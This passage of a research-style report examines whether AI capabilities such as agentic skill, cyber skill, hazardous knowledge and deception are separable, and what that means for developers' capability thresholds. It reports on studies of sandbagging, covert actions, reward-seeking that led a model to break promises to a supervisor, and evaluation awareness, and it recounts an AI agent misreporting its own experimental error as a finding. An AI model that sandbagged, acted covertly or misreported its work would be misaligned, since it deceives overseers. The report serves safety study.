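| Average of the other eleven benchmarks | 0.77 |
| First of the three factors alone | 0.11 |
| All three factors | 0.81 |
| All three factors plus details such as model size | 0.80 |

The first factor's 0.11 is low for a dominant general factor, which should predict nearly as well as the average of the other benchmarks. The program apparently spread general capability over all three factors. This can happen because three factors can reproduce a set of correlations in many rotated versions, and Zhu notes that the data only weakly determine which direction comes out first. The average is therefore the better stand-in for a single general skill.

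By that standard, one number explains 77% of the variance in work-like performance, and two further dimensions explain another 4%. This improvement is small but unlikely to be due to chance (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 5.5 percentage points). The extra dimensions explained more variance on all four benchmarks, though the interval for τ²-Bench included zero.

The improvement does not show that agentic competence is the missing dimension. Three factors also predicted the eight other benchmarks 4.8 points better than an average did, so the extra structure is spread across the whole set. That structure might include a distinction between knowledge and hard reasoning that is unrelated to agentic competence.

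The 77% also relies partly on agentic scores to predict agentic scores. When Zhu withheld Terminal-Bench v2.1, the other eleven benchmarks still included Terminal-Bench Hard and the other three work-like tests. Withholding all four together would be a stricter test, which Zhu did not run. The result would probably not be much worse, because the work-like benchmarks correlate so highly with the academic ones. But Wang and colleagues' study of agent safety found a correlation of only 0.60 between general capability and success at customer-service tasks, which corresponds to 36% of the variance. The share of variance explained depends a good deal on which tests and models an analyst uses.

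### Why the two tests disagree

Zhu's structural test found no separate dimension for work-like tasks, but the predictive test found that one dimension was not enough. Zhu attributes this difference to the tests' different thresholds. In the structural test, parallel analysis would have kept a second component only if its variance exceeded 1.57, and its variance was 0.91. A gain passes the predictive test if it is large relative to its uncertainty, and a few percentage points can be enough.

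Parallel analysis can miss a distinct ability even when the evidence for it is very clear. Suppose that all twelve benchmarks correlate at 0.75, except that the four work-like ones correlate perfectly with one another and so clearly share a distinct ability. The first component would have a variance of 9.51, almost exactly what Zhu observed, but the second would have a variance of only 0.74, so parallel analysis would discard it. Removing the effect of release date would help a little by lowering the general correlation, but even if that correlation fell to 0.55, the second component's variance would reach only 1.28.

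In the same invented case, the average of the other eleven benchmarks would predict a work-like score with an R² of 0.85, while any one of the other work-like benchmarks would predict it perfectly. The prediction test would therefore detect the distinct ability. Zhu's failure to find a separate factor is almost no evidence that none exists. The prediction test is more informative, and its gain of 4 points suggests that any separate dimension is much smaller than in the invented case.

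The gain also depends on the statistical method. Zhu's main results use ridge regression, a linear method that keeps the weights small to avoid fitting noise. Another linear method gave nearly the same gain, 3.6 points. But with two methods that combine many decision trees, random forests and gradient boosting, three factors predicted worse than the plain average, by 23 and 18 points respectively. Zhu had not chosen a method in advance and based the verdict on ridge regression because it had the lowest error.

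That choice is defensible. A decision tree splits models on one input at a time. If general capability is spread over three factor scores, a tree needs many splits to combine them, with only about 77 models in each training set to learn from, while a linear method needs just three weights. The reversal probably reflects this limitation more than an absence of further structure, but it does mean that choosing the wrong method reduces accuracy far more than adding factors improves it.

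### Cheap questions in place of long tasks

The idea of forecasting agentic performance from simpler tests goes back at least to Ruan and colleagues (2024), whom Zhu credits with showing that it can be predicted from a model's position on a few principal components of benchmark scores.

Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, look instead for about 100 individual questions from 19 non-agentic benchmarks that together predict a model's score on an agentic benchmark. Their aim is to save money. They estimate that running Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the 500 tasks of SWE-Bench Verified, a test of software repair, costs about $600. Most of the non-agentic benchmarks cost less than two cents a question.

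They choose questions in two ways. The first favours questions answered correctly mostly by models that score well on the agentic benchmark. The second also favours questions that capture the main patterns in answers across all models and questions. A linear regression then predicts a model's agentic score from its results on the chosen questions. Because each agentic benchmark has only a few hundred tasks, its scores are noisy, so they repeatedly resample the tasks to ensure the regression accounts for the noise.

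Across 14 models and four agentic benchmarks, the predictions were off by less than 4 percentage points on average. The predicted and actual rankings correlated above 0.80, and the method ordered about 85% of model pairs correctly. It cost less than 1% as much as the full evaluations.

The selection could easily have produced a good fit by chance. The 19 benchmarks contain almost 60,000 questions, and with 13 models, about 3,000 questions would correlate with the agentic score at 0.56 or more in either direction even if none were related to it. Song and colleagues guard against this by predicting each model's agentic score from questions they selected using only the other 13. But the sample of 14 models is still small, so the 95% confidence interval around a correlation of 0.80 runs from about 0.47 to 0.93.

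Accurate predictions of this kind are compatible with both one general skill and several. If one skill explains all the scores, almost any set of good questions should predict agentic scores. If agentic competence is a mixture of narrower skills such as planning, tool calling and searching code, questions that test the right mixture should predict them too, and the method looks for that mixture by picking questions separately for each agentic benchmark. A further test could use questions chosen for one agentic benchmark to predict scores on another. If they predicted those scores as well as questions chosen for the second benchmark, the case for one skill would be much stronger.

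An error of 4 points is small compared with the gap between a weak model and a strong one, but it may be larger than the gap between two leading models. The spread of general capability might be half as large among leading models as it is in Zhu's data. If it were, and everything else stayed the same, the average of the other benchmarks would explain about 46% of the variance instead of 77%.

### Models with nearly equal general scores

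Even with an R² of 0.77, two models with the same general score can differ considerably at agentic work. The typical prediction error in Zhu's data was 0.47 standard deviations. If two models' errors are independent, the difference between them has a standard deviation of 0.47 × √2 = 0.67, so models with the same general score would differ by more than half a standard deviation nearly half the time. One version of Grok 4.3 that does not reason at length scored 1.14 standard deviations higher on GDPval than predicted, even when the prediction used the three factors and model details.

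In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. When only software engineering benchmarks were used, Fable led by 167 to 164. These gaps are small. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put Fable's overall score at 166, so two Epoch AI publications differ by two points on the same model, as much as the overall gap Lee reports between the two models.

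Epoch AI also tests models on its own staff's work. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), six models attempted 11 tasks, including graphic design and planning research, and were graded by the standards for human employees. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first, each meeting 65% of the criteria. Hong and colleagues count that as failure, because an employee who submitted such work would have to redo it. In one pilot experiment, Astra allowed the models it was testing too little text, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. Astra then reported this as an important finding about the models.

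*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that the next versions did not tie, although their scores on the general index were about equal. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. None of the six models compared met the employee standard.

A difference of 17 points is large, but the number of tasks is small. If there were again 11 tasks, and the gap between the two models varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points, the 95% confidence interval for the average gap would run from about 0 to 34 points. Striking pairs are also easy to find, because six models make 15 pairs and someone looking for a contrast will naturally report the largest. The previous versions of the two models also had similar general scores but tied at real work, so the same two developers' models can look equally good or very different at real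 work when their general scores are similar.

A model that did better than its general score predicts on several different agentic tests would be stronger evidence for a separate agentic ability. Anthropic's models show some sign of this. They score high on the second dimension that Epoch AI found in its benchmark data, which gives agentic tasks high weights. Fable 5.1 led on software engineering with a lower general score, and Fable 5.2 led on real work with an equal general score. But all three results come from Epoch AI, the first two use overlapping benchmarks, and Fable 5.1 did not lead on Epoch AI's own tasks.

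### Long tasks and tasks that need judgment

The evaluation organisation METR measures agentic competence by time. A model's 50% time horizon, as Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) and other METR researchers defined it, is the time that people typically need for tasks on which the model succeeds half the time. The estimate comes from a curve like the one in item response theory, with the logarithm of human time as a task's difficulty:

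P(success) = σ(a(log h − log t)).

Here t is how long a person takes, h is the model's time horizon, and a sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model has a 50% chance of succeeding.

The best models' horizon was around 50 minutes in early 2025. By November 2026 it had reached up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

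The formula gives each model a single ability and each task a single difficulty, so a time horizon assumes that agentic competence has one dimension. Results from other kinds of work cast doubt on that assumption. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. That is close to half, which corresponds to a horizon of a few hours instead of 27. Some of the difference may come from which tasks researchers chose to hand over, and the models may have differed. OpenAI's figures also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

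Results also depend on how the work is scored. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents do substantially worse when a person judges the whole piece of work than when a program checks the result. Human completion times add further uncertainty because, as of its January 2026 update, METR (2026) had measured them for only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and had estimated the rest.

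METR has also given models tasks that depend on judgment. When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. Hong and colleagues found a similar divide at Epoch AI, where models did better at coding and data analysis than at open-ended work. The likely reason is reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for correct results. This is much easier when a program can check them.

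These findings show that agentic competence varies greatly between kinds of task. This is evidence of several dimensions only if the pattern differs between models. To test that, METR or Epoch AI would have to compare the *ranking* of many models on checkable tasks with their ranking on tasks that need judgment.

### Cyber skill

The sharpest contrast between models with similar general scores comes from *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI built Zero Energy, a simulated company network for models to break into. Security specialists reviewed the design, and AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that nobody deliberately planted a way in. Both Astra models succeeded in every run they completed, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. In Lee's figures, GPT-6 Astra was only four points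 ahead of Sol on the general index.

A small general improvement can take a model from no successes on a long attack to nothing but successes, so the Astra models' results do not require a cyber skill that the index misses. Suppose an attack takes 50 steps and a single failure ends it. A model that succeeds at 90% of steps will complete the attack about 0.5% of the time (0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005), while a model that succeeds at 99.5% of steps will complete it 78% of the time. Real attacks allow some recovery from mistakes, so the effect may be weaker.

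Comparing three models from one developer also cannot separate cyber skill from everything else that changed between versions. AISI expects to test other developers' models, which would be more informative. Claude Fable 5.1 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon both scored 166 in Mantell and Stewart's figures, slightly below GPT-6 Astra. If general capability determines success, the two should do about equally well on Zero Energy. If one solved it reliably and the other never did, that would be better evidence of a specific skill, especially if the same model also did better on a different cyber test. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for its tests, and other developers would have to allow the same, because a refusal would look like a lack of skill.

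Epoch AI has compared cyber skill across a wider group of models. According to Mantell and Stewart, the best open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, scores about as well on cybersecurity as the best closed models did six to seven months earlier. Open-weight models may trail by a similar margin at everything, so this lag does not by itself show that cyber skill is separate. Testing that requires comparing the lag in cybersecurity with the lag in general capability on the same models. Each lag depends on a handful of leading models, so one new release could change it by months.

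## Experiments that change one ability and watch the others

Correlations across finished models don't show why two scores rise together. An experiment can help explain this by changing a single model and testing it before and after. If the change moves one score but not the other, the two abilities are separable in that model, even if they correlate closely across models.

The common-factor model makes this more exact. If an intervention moves only the general factor, the changes on two tests must stand in the same ratio as their loadings:

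change on test 2 / change on test 1 = λ₂ / λ₁.

Suppose a test of hazardous knowledge has a loading of 0.89 on the general factor and a general exam has a loading of 0.80. If an intervention reduces general skill enough to lower the hazardous-knowledge score by 2 standard deviations, it should also lower the exam score by about 1.8. An intervention that lowers the hazardous-knowledge score but leaves the exam score unchanged has acted on something specific to hazardous knowledge.

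### Why one separation is not enough

Two tests of the same ability can seem to measure separate abilities if one test is more sensitive than the other. Suppose an intervention lowers a model's chance of getting any one step right from 99.5% to 98%. Its score on a quiz with one-step questions falls by only 1.5 points, but its success rate on a 50-step task like the cyberattack described earlier falls from 78% to 36%. The model seems to have lost much of its agentic competence and kept its knowledge, although only one ability changed.

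Neuropsychologists test whether two abilities are distinct by looking for a double dissociation. If a brain injury impairs a patient's speech but not comprehension, both may still depend on one shared ability, with speech demanding more of it. A second patient who speaks fluently but understands little rules that out, because damage to a shared ability would not impair the easier task and spare the harder one. The same test for AI models requires two interventions, such as one that changes situational awareness but not deception skill and another that does the reverse.

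### Removing hazardous knowledge

Hazardous knowledge is a hard test of whether dangerous capabilities are separable, because WMDP scores follow general capability so closely across models. Li and colleagues, who published WMDP in 2024, also worked on unlearning, which trains a finished model further to suppress particular knowledge. This suppression has proved shallow, and *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that a few hundred steps of further training can consistently undo the suppression achieved by existing methods.

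O'Brien and colleagues kept knowledge of dangerous biology out of some models from the start. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, that differed only in their training text. They trained one on all the text. For the most strictly filtered model, they removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list drawn from papers on dangerous biology, about 8% of the main training set. They replaced the removed text so that all the models trained on the same amount.

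The unfiltered model scored about 50% on WMDP's biology questions, only slightly above the 46% from always choosing the longest answer. The team therefore dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than guessing on that version. They showed no apparent net loss on general tests, including the 53 MMLU subjects least related to the filtered text.

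General capability can therefore develop normally without this hazardous knowledge. The two are closely correlated across models, probably because most developers train on similar web text and larger models retain more of it. But nobody has shown the reverse, a model that keeps its hazardous knowledge after losing its general ability. Such a model may be impossible, since it would still have to understand the questions.

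The filtered models lacked certain facts but could still use them when the prompt supplied them. They answered questions well about a relevant research abstract that O'Brien and colleagues put in the prompt, so a filtered model with a search tool might be nearly as capable as an unfiltered one.

### Hidden and lost abilities

A low score after an intervention may mean that the model still has the ability but does not use it. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 3.3 70B on 1,000 WMDP questions. It answered 58.6% correctly under normal instructions and 15.6% when told to underperform. Guessing would give 25%, so the model must have recognised many right answers and avoided them. If it had aimed for 25% instead, it would have been much harder to distinguish from a model that did not know the answers.

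Nguyen and colleagues then tried to recover the lost accuracy by adjusting the model's internal activations. The best adjustment regained a quarter of the 43 lost points, bringing accuracy to about 26%, hardly better than guessing. Adding a sentence that told the model it was in deployment regained 83% of the lost points. An evaluator who had only adjusted activations might have concluded that the model had lost the knowledge.

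Further training on unrelated text is a better way to tell whether knowledge is hidden or lost. O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, which trains a finished model so that hazardous text scrambles its internal activations. Both methods produced low scores on hazardous knowledge and had little effect on general scores. When the team then trained the models further on ordinary encyclopedia articles, the circuit-broken models quickly regained their hazardous knowledge, but the filtered models did not. Since the articles were not about dangerous biology, the circuit-broken models must have had most of that knowledge all along.

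The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of text about dangerous biology. So although the two methods gave similar test results, only filtering is good evidence that a model can lack this knowledge and keep its general ability.

### Training against covert actions

The main experiments on deception change a tendency instead of a skill. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes joint work with Apollo Research on covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to a task. OpenAI trained o3 and o4-mini to read and reason about a set of written rules against covert actions before acting. Across 26 evaluations that separate researchers had built, o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%, and o4-mini's from 8.7% to 0.3%.

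The same training increased evaluation awareness, which can lower the rate by itself. When the researchers removed remarks about being tested from a model's written reasoning, it acted covertly more often. When they added such remarks, it did so less often. If a is the share of test runs in which a model recognises the test, then

covert rate = a × (rate when aware) + (1 − a) × (rate when unaware).

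Awareness alone could explain o3's improvement only if the model acted covertly in no more than 0.4% of the runs where it recognised a test, and if the share of runs where it failed to recognise one shrank more than thirtyfold, for example from 65% to 2%. That seems unlikely, so the training probably also changed the model's tendency to act covertly. But OpenAI gives no figure for the rise in awareness, so nobody can say how much of the improvement would carry over to real use.

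On conversations that resemble ordinary ChatGPT use, the training only about halved deception, from 31.4% to 14.2%, which suggests that less of the reduction would carry over to real use. OpenAI warns that these figures are hard to compare with the earlier ones because they were scored differently, and says evaluation awareness may be one reason for the smaller fall.

Covert actions and evaluation awareness moved in opposite directions, so they are different quantities, though a change in one affects the other. The announcement includes no general capability scores, so it is unclear what else the training changed.

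### Reward-seeking during one training run

Reward-seeking is a model's tendency to do whatever it believes its grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores the model's outputs, usually in training. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) measured this tendency at four stages of a single o3 training run, which was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training.

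At each stage they trained two copies of the model on invented articles, memos and textbooks. One copy read that the grader preferred a certain coding style and that another authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, preferred the opposite. The other copy read the reverse. If R is the share of programs in that style, the measure is

gap = logit R(grader prefers it) − logit R(grader opposes it),

where logit p = log(p / (1 − p)). A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. The logit keeps gaps comparable when a style is already very common or very rare.

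Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap rose during training whenever the grader was one of the two authorities in conflict. It changed much less when the conflict was between two others, such as users and leadership. Højmark and colleagues conclude that the model did not simply become more responsive to authority in general. The comparison is slightly weaker evidence than it looks, because a model that absorbed the documents better at later stages would also show a larger existing preference for the grader, while a gap near zero would stay there. The researchers examined this explanation and several others, and found that none accounted for the rise.

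They also ran a version about honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then either break the promise or leave its coding task unfinished:

| Stage of training | Broke promise, grader rewards finishing | Broke promise, grader rewards honesty | Gap in logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The comparison along the bottom row matters most for separability. Both late copies came from the same checkpoint and differed only in the text they had been given, so they were probably about equally skilled at deceiving, but one broke its promise almost ten times as often. A second test, on falsifying regulatory reports, showed the same pattern. A model's rate of deception can therefore change greatly without any obvious change in its skill, although Højmark and colleagues did not measure skill separately.

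The comparison between stages is harder to interpret. The run was meant to make the model more capable, so reward-seeking and general capability rose together, and the experiment held neither fixed.

### Ten tendencies in small models

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) checked capability directly. They had AI agents devise training methods to reduce ten alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy and power-seeking, in open models with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. The agents improved each model on three to five benchmarks for one failure. Chen and colleagues then tested the model on another benchmark that the agents had not seen.

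Scores on the unseen benchmark improved for all ten failures. Because the same training changed scores on several tests of one tendency, this is evidence of convergent validity that correlations between finished models cannot provide. However, the researchers had chosen unseen benchmarks that involve the same mechanism. For deception, that mechanism was lying under pressure. They distinguish this from lying on instruction and caution that a remedy for one may not work for the other.

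MMLU scores held steady or rose for eight of the ten models. Scores on GSM8K, the arithmetic test, held steady or rose for seven, but fell by 10 points after the training against reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored). Scores on IFEval, the test of following explicit instructions, fell for all ten models, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them.

The agents' methods had passed a capability check despite these drops. The check rejected a method only if the 95% confidence intervals before and after training did not overlap. With 200 IFEval prompts, each interval extends about six points either way, so Chen and colleagues estimate that a method failed only if its score dropped by more than roughly 11 to 13 points. Any one of the drops could be noise, but it is unlikely that all ten scores fell by chance. Although the ten cases involve only five base models, all five would fall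 by chance only about 3% of the time even if results for the same base model always agreed.

Training can therefore reduce these tendencies without a consistent loss of knowledge, but it has side effects. These fit the earlier factor analysis, in which IFEval scores depended much more on instruction tuning than on model size. Training against a bad tendency seems to disturb other behaviors learned in late-stage training more than it disturbs general capability.

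Small models may be a poor guide to larger ones. A model with 2 billion parameters has little skill in planning or strategic deception to lose, so an experiment on it could not detect the loss, though the methods kept working on models up to 4.7 times larger. In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 against all ten failures together. The resulting model scored 65% on a behavioural audit, compared with 72% for the released model. The winning method also had to pass a check for increased evaluation awareness, so better conduct in an audit need not depend on a large rise in awareness. Because this experiment changed all ten tendencies at once, it cannot show that they are separable.

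### Raising and lowering introspection

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports attempts to increase and decrease one kind of self-knowledge. The experimenters added a pattern representing a word, such as "bread", to the activations of Gemma 3 27B. They then asked the model whether it detected an injected thought and what the thought was about.

To lower detection, they found internal features that promote the answer "No" and reset them to the values they have without an injection. Detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they made the model begin its answer by saying that it had detected a thought, its accuracy at naming the word fell only from 57.7% to 46.2%. Detecting an injection and naming it are thus partly separate, though some of the fall in detection may just come from the model becoming more likely to answer "No".

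To raise detection, they removed the internal direction associated with refusing requests. Correct detections rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. A standard measure from signal detection theory separates real sensitivity from readiness to say yes:

d′ = z(correct detections) − z(false alarms),

where z converts a percentage into standard deviations on a normal curve. After the change, d′ was about 1.8. If the original false-alarm rate was really 0.1%, which a thousand trials could easily miss, d′ was about 1.8 before the change as well. The model may have become more willing to report injections without becoming any better at sensing them. This fits the paper's own view that default prompting brings out too little of an ability the model already has.

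A second method added a single trained vector to the model's activations. It raised detection by 75 points on words the model had not trained on, with no false alarms. The effects on other tests were uneven:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting made-up content in dialogues | 73.9% | 74.7% |
| Spotting made-up content in summaries | 70.9% | 67.9% |
| Fully complying with jailbreak prompts | 40.2% | 42.6% |
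| Admitting that a hint changed its answer (MMLU) | 37.5% | 21.5% |
| Recognising words that someone else put in its mouth | 36.3% | 16.1% |

The last row is the most informative, because recognising one's own words is also a form of self-knowledge. False alarms on that test fell too, from 5.6% to 3.1%, so part of the decline is a greater readiness to claim any text as its own. But d′ also fell, from about 1.24 to 0.88. If both tests measured one introspective ability, raising it should have improved both scores. However, the vector also roughly halved the length of many answers, and the paper attributes much of the damage to this terser, more assertive style. The result is a reason not to generalise from one introspection test to another, but it is not a double dissociation.

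### Abilities that are hard to isolate

Hazardous biology is unusually easy to separate from other abilities because it consists of precise facts found in a small share of documents. When other researchers filtered harmful text out of training data, their models were sometimes less robust to attacks than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge but not for tendencies, such as producing toxic text, that a model can show without such knowledge.

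Like those tendencies, planning skill is probably hard to remove by filtering the training data. Recipes, computer programs, novels and project reports all contain plans, so a filter that removed every example would leave little to train on. None of these experiments removed agentic competence while preserving everything else, but that may reflect the limits of the available methods more than how abilities are organised.

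Agentic skill is easier to add than to remove, and the evidence from adding it suggests that it may not be separable from evaluation awareness. OpenAI found that ordinary reinforcement learning for capabilities unintentionally increased evaluation awareness too. The cause could be a general improvement in reasoning, or the model could be learning to notice the many signs of a grader in its training tasks. A developer could distinguish these explanations by training two copies of one model on the same long tasks and disguising the signs of grading for one copy. If both copies became equally competent but only the copy with undisguised signs became more aware of tests, agentic competence and evaluation awareness would be separable.

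## What the evidence implies for capability thresholds

Developers have to decide whether a new model needs more safeguards before anyone has settled how separable its abilities are. A developer could place every threshold on a single scale if dangerous capability evaluations mostly measure the same general skill, but would need a separate test for each threshold if they measure distinct capacities. Developers have mostly written their frameworks as if the capacities were distinct, but they often fall back on general measures when applying those frameworks.

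### Separate thresholds for separate dangers

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists other areas that OpenAI studies but does not yet track in this way, including sandbagging and long-range autonomy. OpenAI therefore has no threshold for deception or for agentic competence as such.

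OpenAI's models have reached these levels at different times. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes that model as OpenAI's first general-purpose model with safeguards for High cyber capability. Five months later, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in its Astra model. Reaching thresholds in different areas on different dates would not prove that the capacities are distinct, because the thresholds may be set at different points on one scale.

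Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds. The first covers helping people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, and the second covers replacing the scarce experts needed to develop new ones. The third applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have enough autonomy and capacity for subterfuge to make catastrophic sabotage plausible. The fourth is the automation of research. Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed a threshold by arguing from all the evidence, because it does not fix in advance which evaluations decide this.

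Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has levels for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and machine-learning research. A model reaches the lower level for stealth and situational awareness only if it can discover and use details of its deployment (situational awareness) and can also get around basic oversight (stealth), so a high score on a situational awareness test alone is not enough.

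The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, lists four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Developers who sign the Code define tiers for each risk in terms of capabilities, and may also use propensities.

### Where general measures come in

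How much testing a model gets often depends on general measures. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, whatever the model can do. Under the Code, a developer can skip independent external evaluation of a risk if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already passed a full assessment. To qualify, the new model must score no more than negligibly higher on simple benchmarks relevant to that risk and have no known differences that would make it more dangerous.

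Google DeepMind runs a full assessment before it first releases a new frontier model outside the company. For later versions, it uses the model's origin, size and scores on general benchmarks to judge whether performance has risen enough to require another full assessment. It may also run shortened versions of its domain tests.

Anthropic also assesses new models by comparing them with earlier ones. In Claude Sonnet 5's system card, it concluded that the model did not cross the threshold for automated AI research because it was less capable than Claude Mythos 5 on every automated evaluation. Anthropic made a weaker claim about Claude Opus 5, judging its alignment risk very low partly because it was "not more capable overall" than Claude Fable 5. A model that scores lower on every relevant test is unlikely to exceed the earlier model in a dangerous skill, but a model with a lower average can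 still have one very high score.

Anthropic's research threshold is partly a threshold on general capability. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or if AI appears to have doubled the rate of progress in aggregate capabilities. Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one, so if training resources and methods together normally improve ninefold in a year, they would improve 81-fold (9 × 9) at the doubled rate.

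Separate tests for this threshold have become less useful because recent models beat the best human scores on many of them. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic relied instead on staff experience, internal measures of research speed and its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Mythos 5.1 scored 162.0 on the index, Opus 5 scored 160.7 and Mythos 5 scored 159.5. The 95% confidence interval for Mythos 5.1 is 158.2 to 169.0, so the index cannot reliably rank these three models.

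CoBench, a domain test in which a model must find the causes of real engineering problems that Anthropic's staff had solved, gave a different order. Mythos 5.1 scored slightly below Opus 5, though Anthropic suspects this is an artefact of the test. All three models scored below the 85% that Anthropic would expect of a model able to replace its researchers, so their order did not affect the decision.

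Whether the next model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had crossed the research threshold was more contentious. Anthropic found that it had not. METR (2026) judged the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) rejected Anthropic's finding in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, citing METR's estimate that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic about 1.9-fold.

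That estimate may not measure what the threshold requires. In July 2026 Anthropic specified that steady progress does not count as crossing the threshold, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. AI could therefore double a company's rate of progress without the company crossing the threshold, if other sources of progress had slowed down. Part of the dispute is about whether to compare progress with its past rate or with what it would have been without AI, and better capability tests would not settle that.

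### The cost of dropping a domain test

Suppose a developer stops running a domain test and predicts its score from a general index. With both scores in standard deviations across models, the best linear prediction is the correlation r times the general score. The prediction errors have a standard deviation of √(1 − r²). If the predicted score is m below the threshold and the errors are normal, the chance that the model is really above the threshold is

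Φ(−m / √(1 − r²)),

where Φ gives the share of a normal curve to the left of a point. With r = 0.79, the typical error is 0.61. A prediction one standard deviation below the threshold is then 1/0.61 = 1.63 typical errors away, which leaves a 5% chance that the model is above it.

| Correlation | Typical error | Chance of being above the threshold | The same, if targeted training adds 0.5 | Margin needed for a 1% chance |
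|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.80 | 11% | 27% | 1.9 |
| 0.79 | 0.61 | 5% | 21% | 1.4 |
| 0.9 | 0.44 | 1% | 13% | 1.0 |

Wang and colleagues found correlations close to these for customer-service tasks, as did Zhu for pairs of benchmarks and Ai2 for WMDP. Some of the scatter in such data is noise in the domain test, so a model's true ability is somewhat less likely to exceed the threshold than the table shows.

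Even a 5% chance of error per threshold adds up when a developer has several thresholds. If a model's predicted scores are one standard deviation below each of five thresholds and the errors are independent, there is a 23% chance that the model is actually above at least one of them.

The risk is greater at the frontier because a new model is usually more capable than the models from which the developer estimated the correlation. The uncertainty of a prediction from n earlier models is

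typical error × √(1 + 1/n + d²/(n − 1)),

where d is how many standard deviations the new model's general score is above their average. With 30 earlier models and a new one three standard deviations above their average, the typical error rises from 0.61 to 0.71, and the 5% chance becomes about 8%. With only ten earlier models it becomes about 13%.

These figures still assume that the relation remains linear. A line fitted to weaker models would miss a sudden rise, such as the one in success on long cyberattacks, and the formula does not include this error.

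If targeted training on cyber tasks raises a model's cyber skill by half a standard deviation more than its general score predicts, the chance of a miss at r = 0.9 increases from 1% to 13%. If the training adds a full standard deviation, the chance is 50% whatever the correlation. A high correlation among earlier models therefore gives little protection if developers change how they train the next one, and outsiders may not know about the change.

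### Three policies

The best argument for using one general index for every capability threshold is that domain tests can fail in ways that the index does not. Refusals lowered Mythos 5.1's scores in several of Anthropic's chemical and biological evaluations, so Anthropic took some results from an earlier version without the usual safeguards. A model can also deliberately underperform on a test that is obviously about weapons, as Llama 3.3 70B did when Nguyen and colleagues told it to. Hiding general ability across dozens of ordinary benchmarks would be harder, especially as customers pay for that ability. An index also remains useful after models reach the top of a particular test.

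General improvement can also be dangerous in itself. Anthropic acknowledges that its automated biology tests may miss the risk from general gains that make biological research more productive. But a developer who used only an index could not detect a model that was exceptional in one dangerous area, and the table suggests that such models would not be very rare.

A developer could use a general capability index to decide which models need domain tests. A low score would exempt a model, while a high score would trigger the tests without establishing that the model is dangerous. Suppose a domain's capability threshold is two standard deviations above the average model, so about 2.3% of models exceed it, and the developer wants no exempted model to have more than a 1% chance of exceeding it. If the correlation between the general score and the domain capability is 0.9, the developer must test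 about 14% of models. That share rises to 23% at a correlation of 0.79 and 41% at 0.6.

The policy avoids the most testing for small models and minor updates. A new frontier model will nearly always trigger the tests, so the policy avoids little testing for these models but also does little harm. Its weakness is targeted training, which can raise a dangerous skill without raising the index. A developer can reduce this risk by adding triggers that do not depend on general scores, such as new training data in a dangerous area. Google DeepMind considers a model's origin alongside its benchmark scores, which could serve this purpose.

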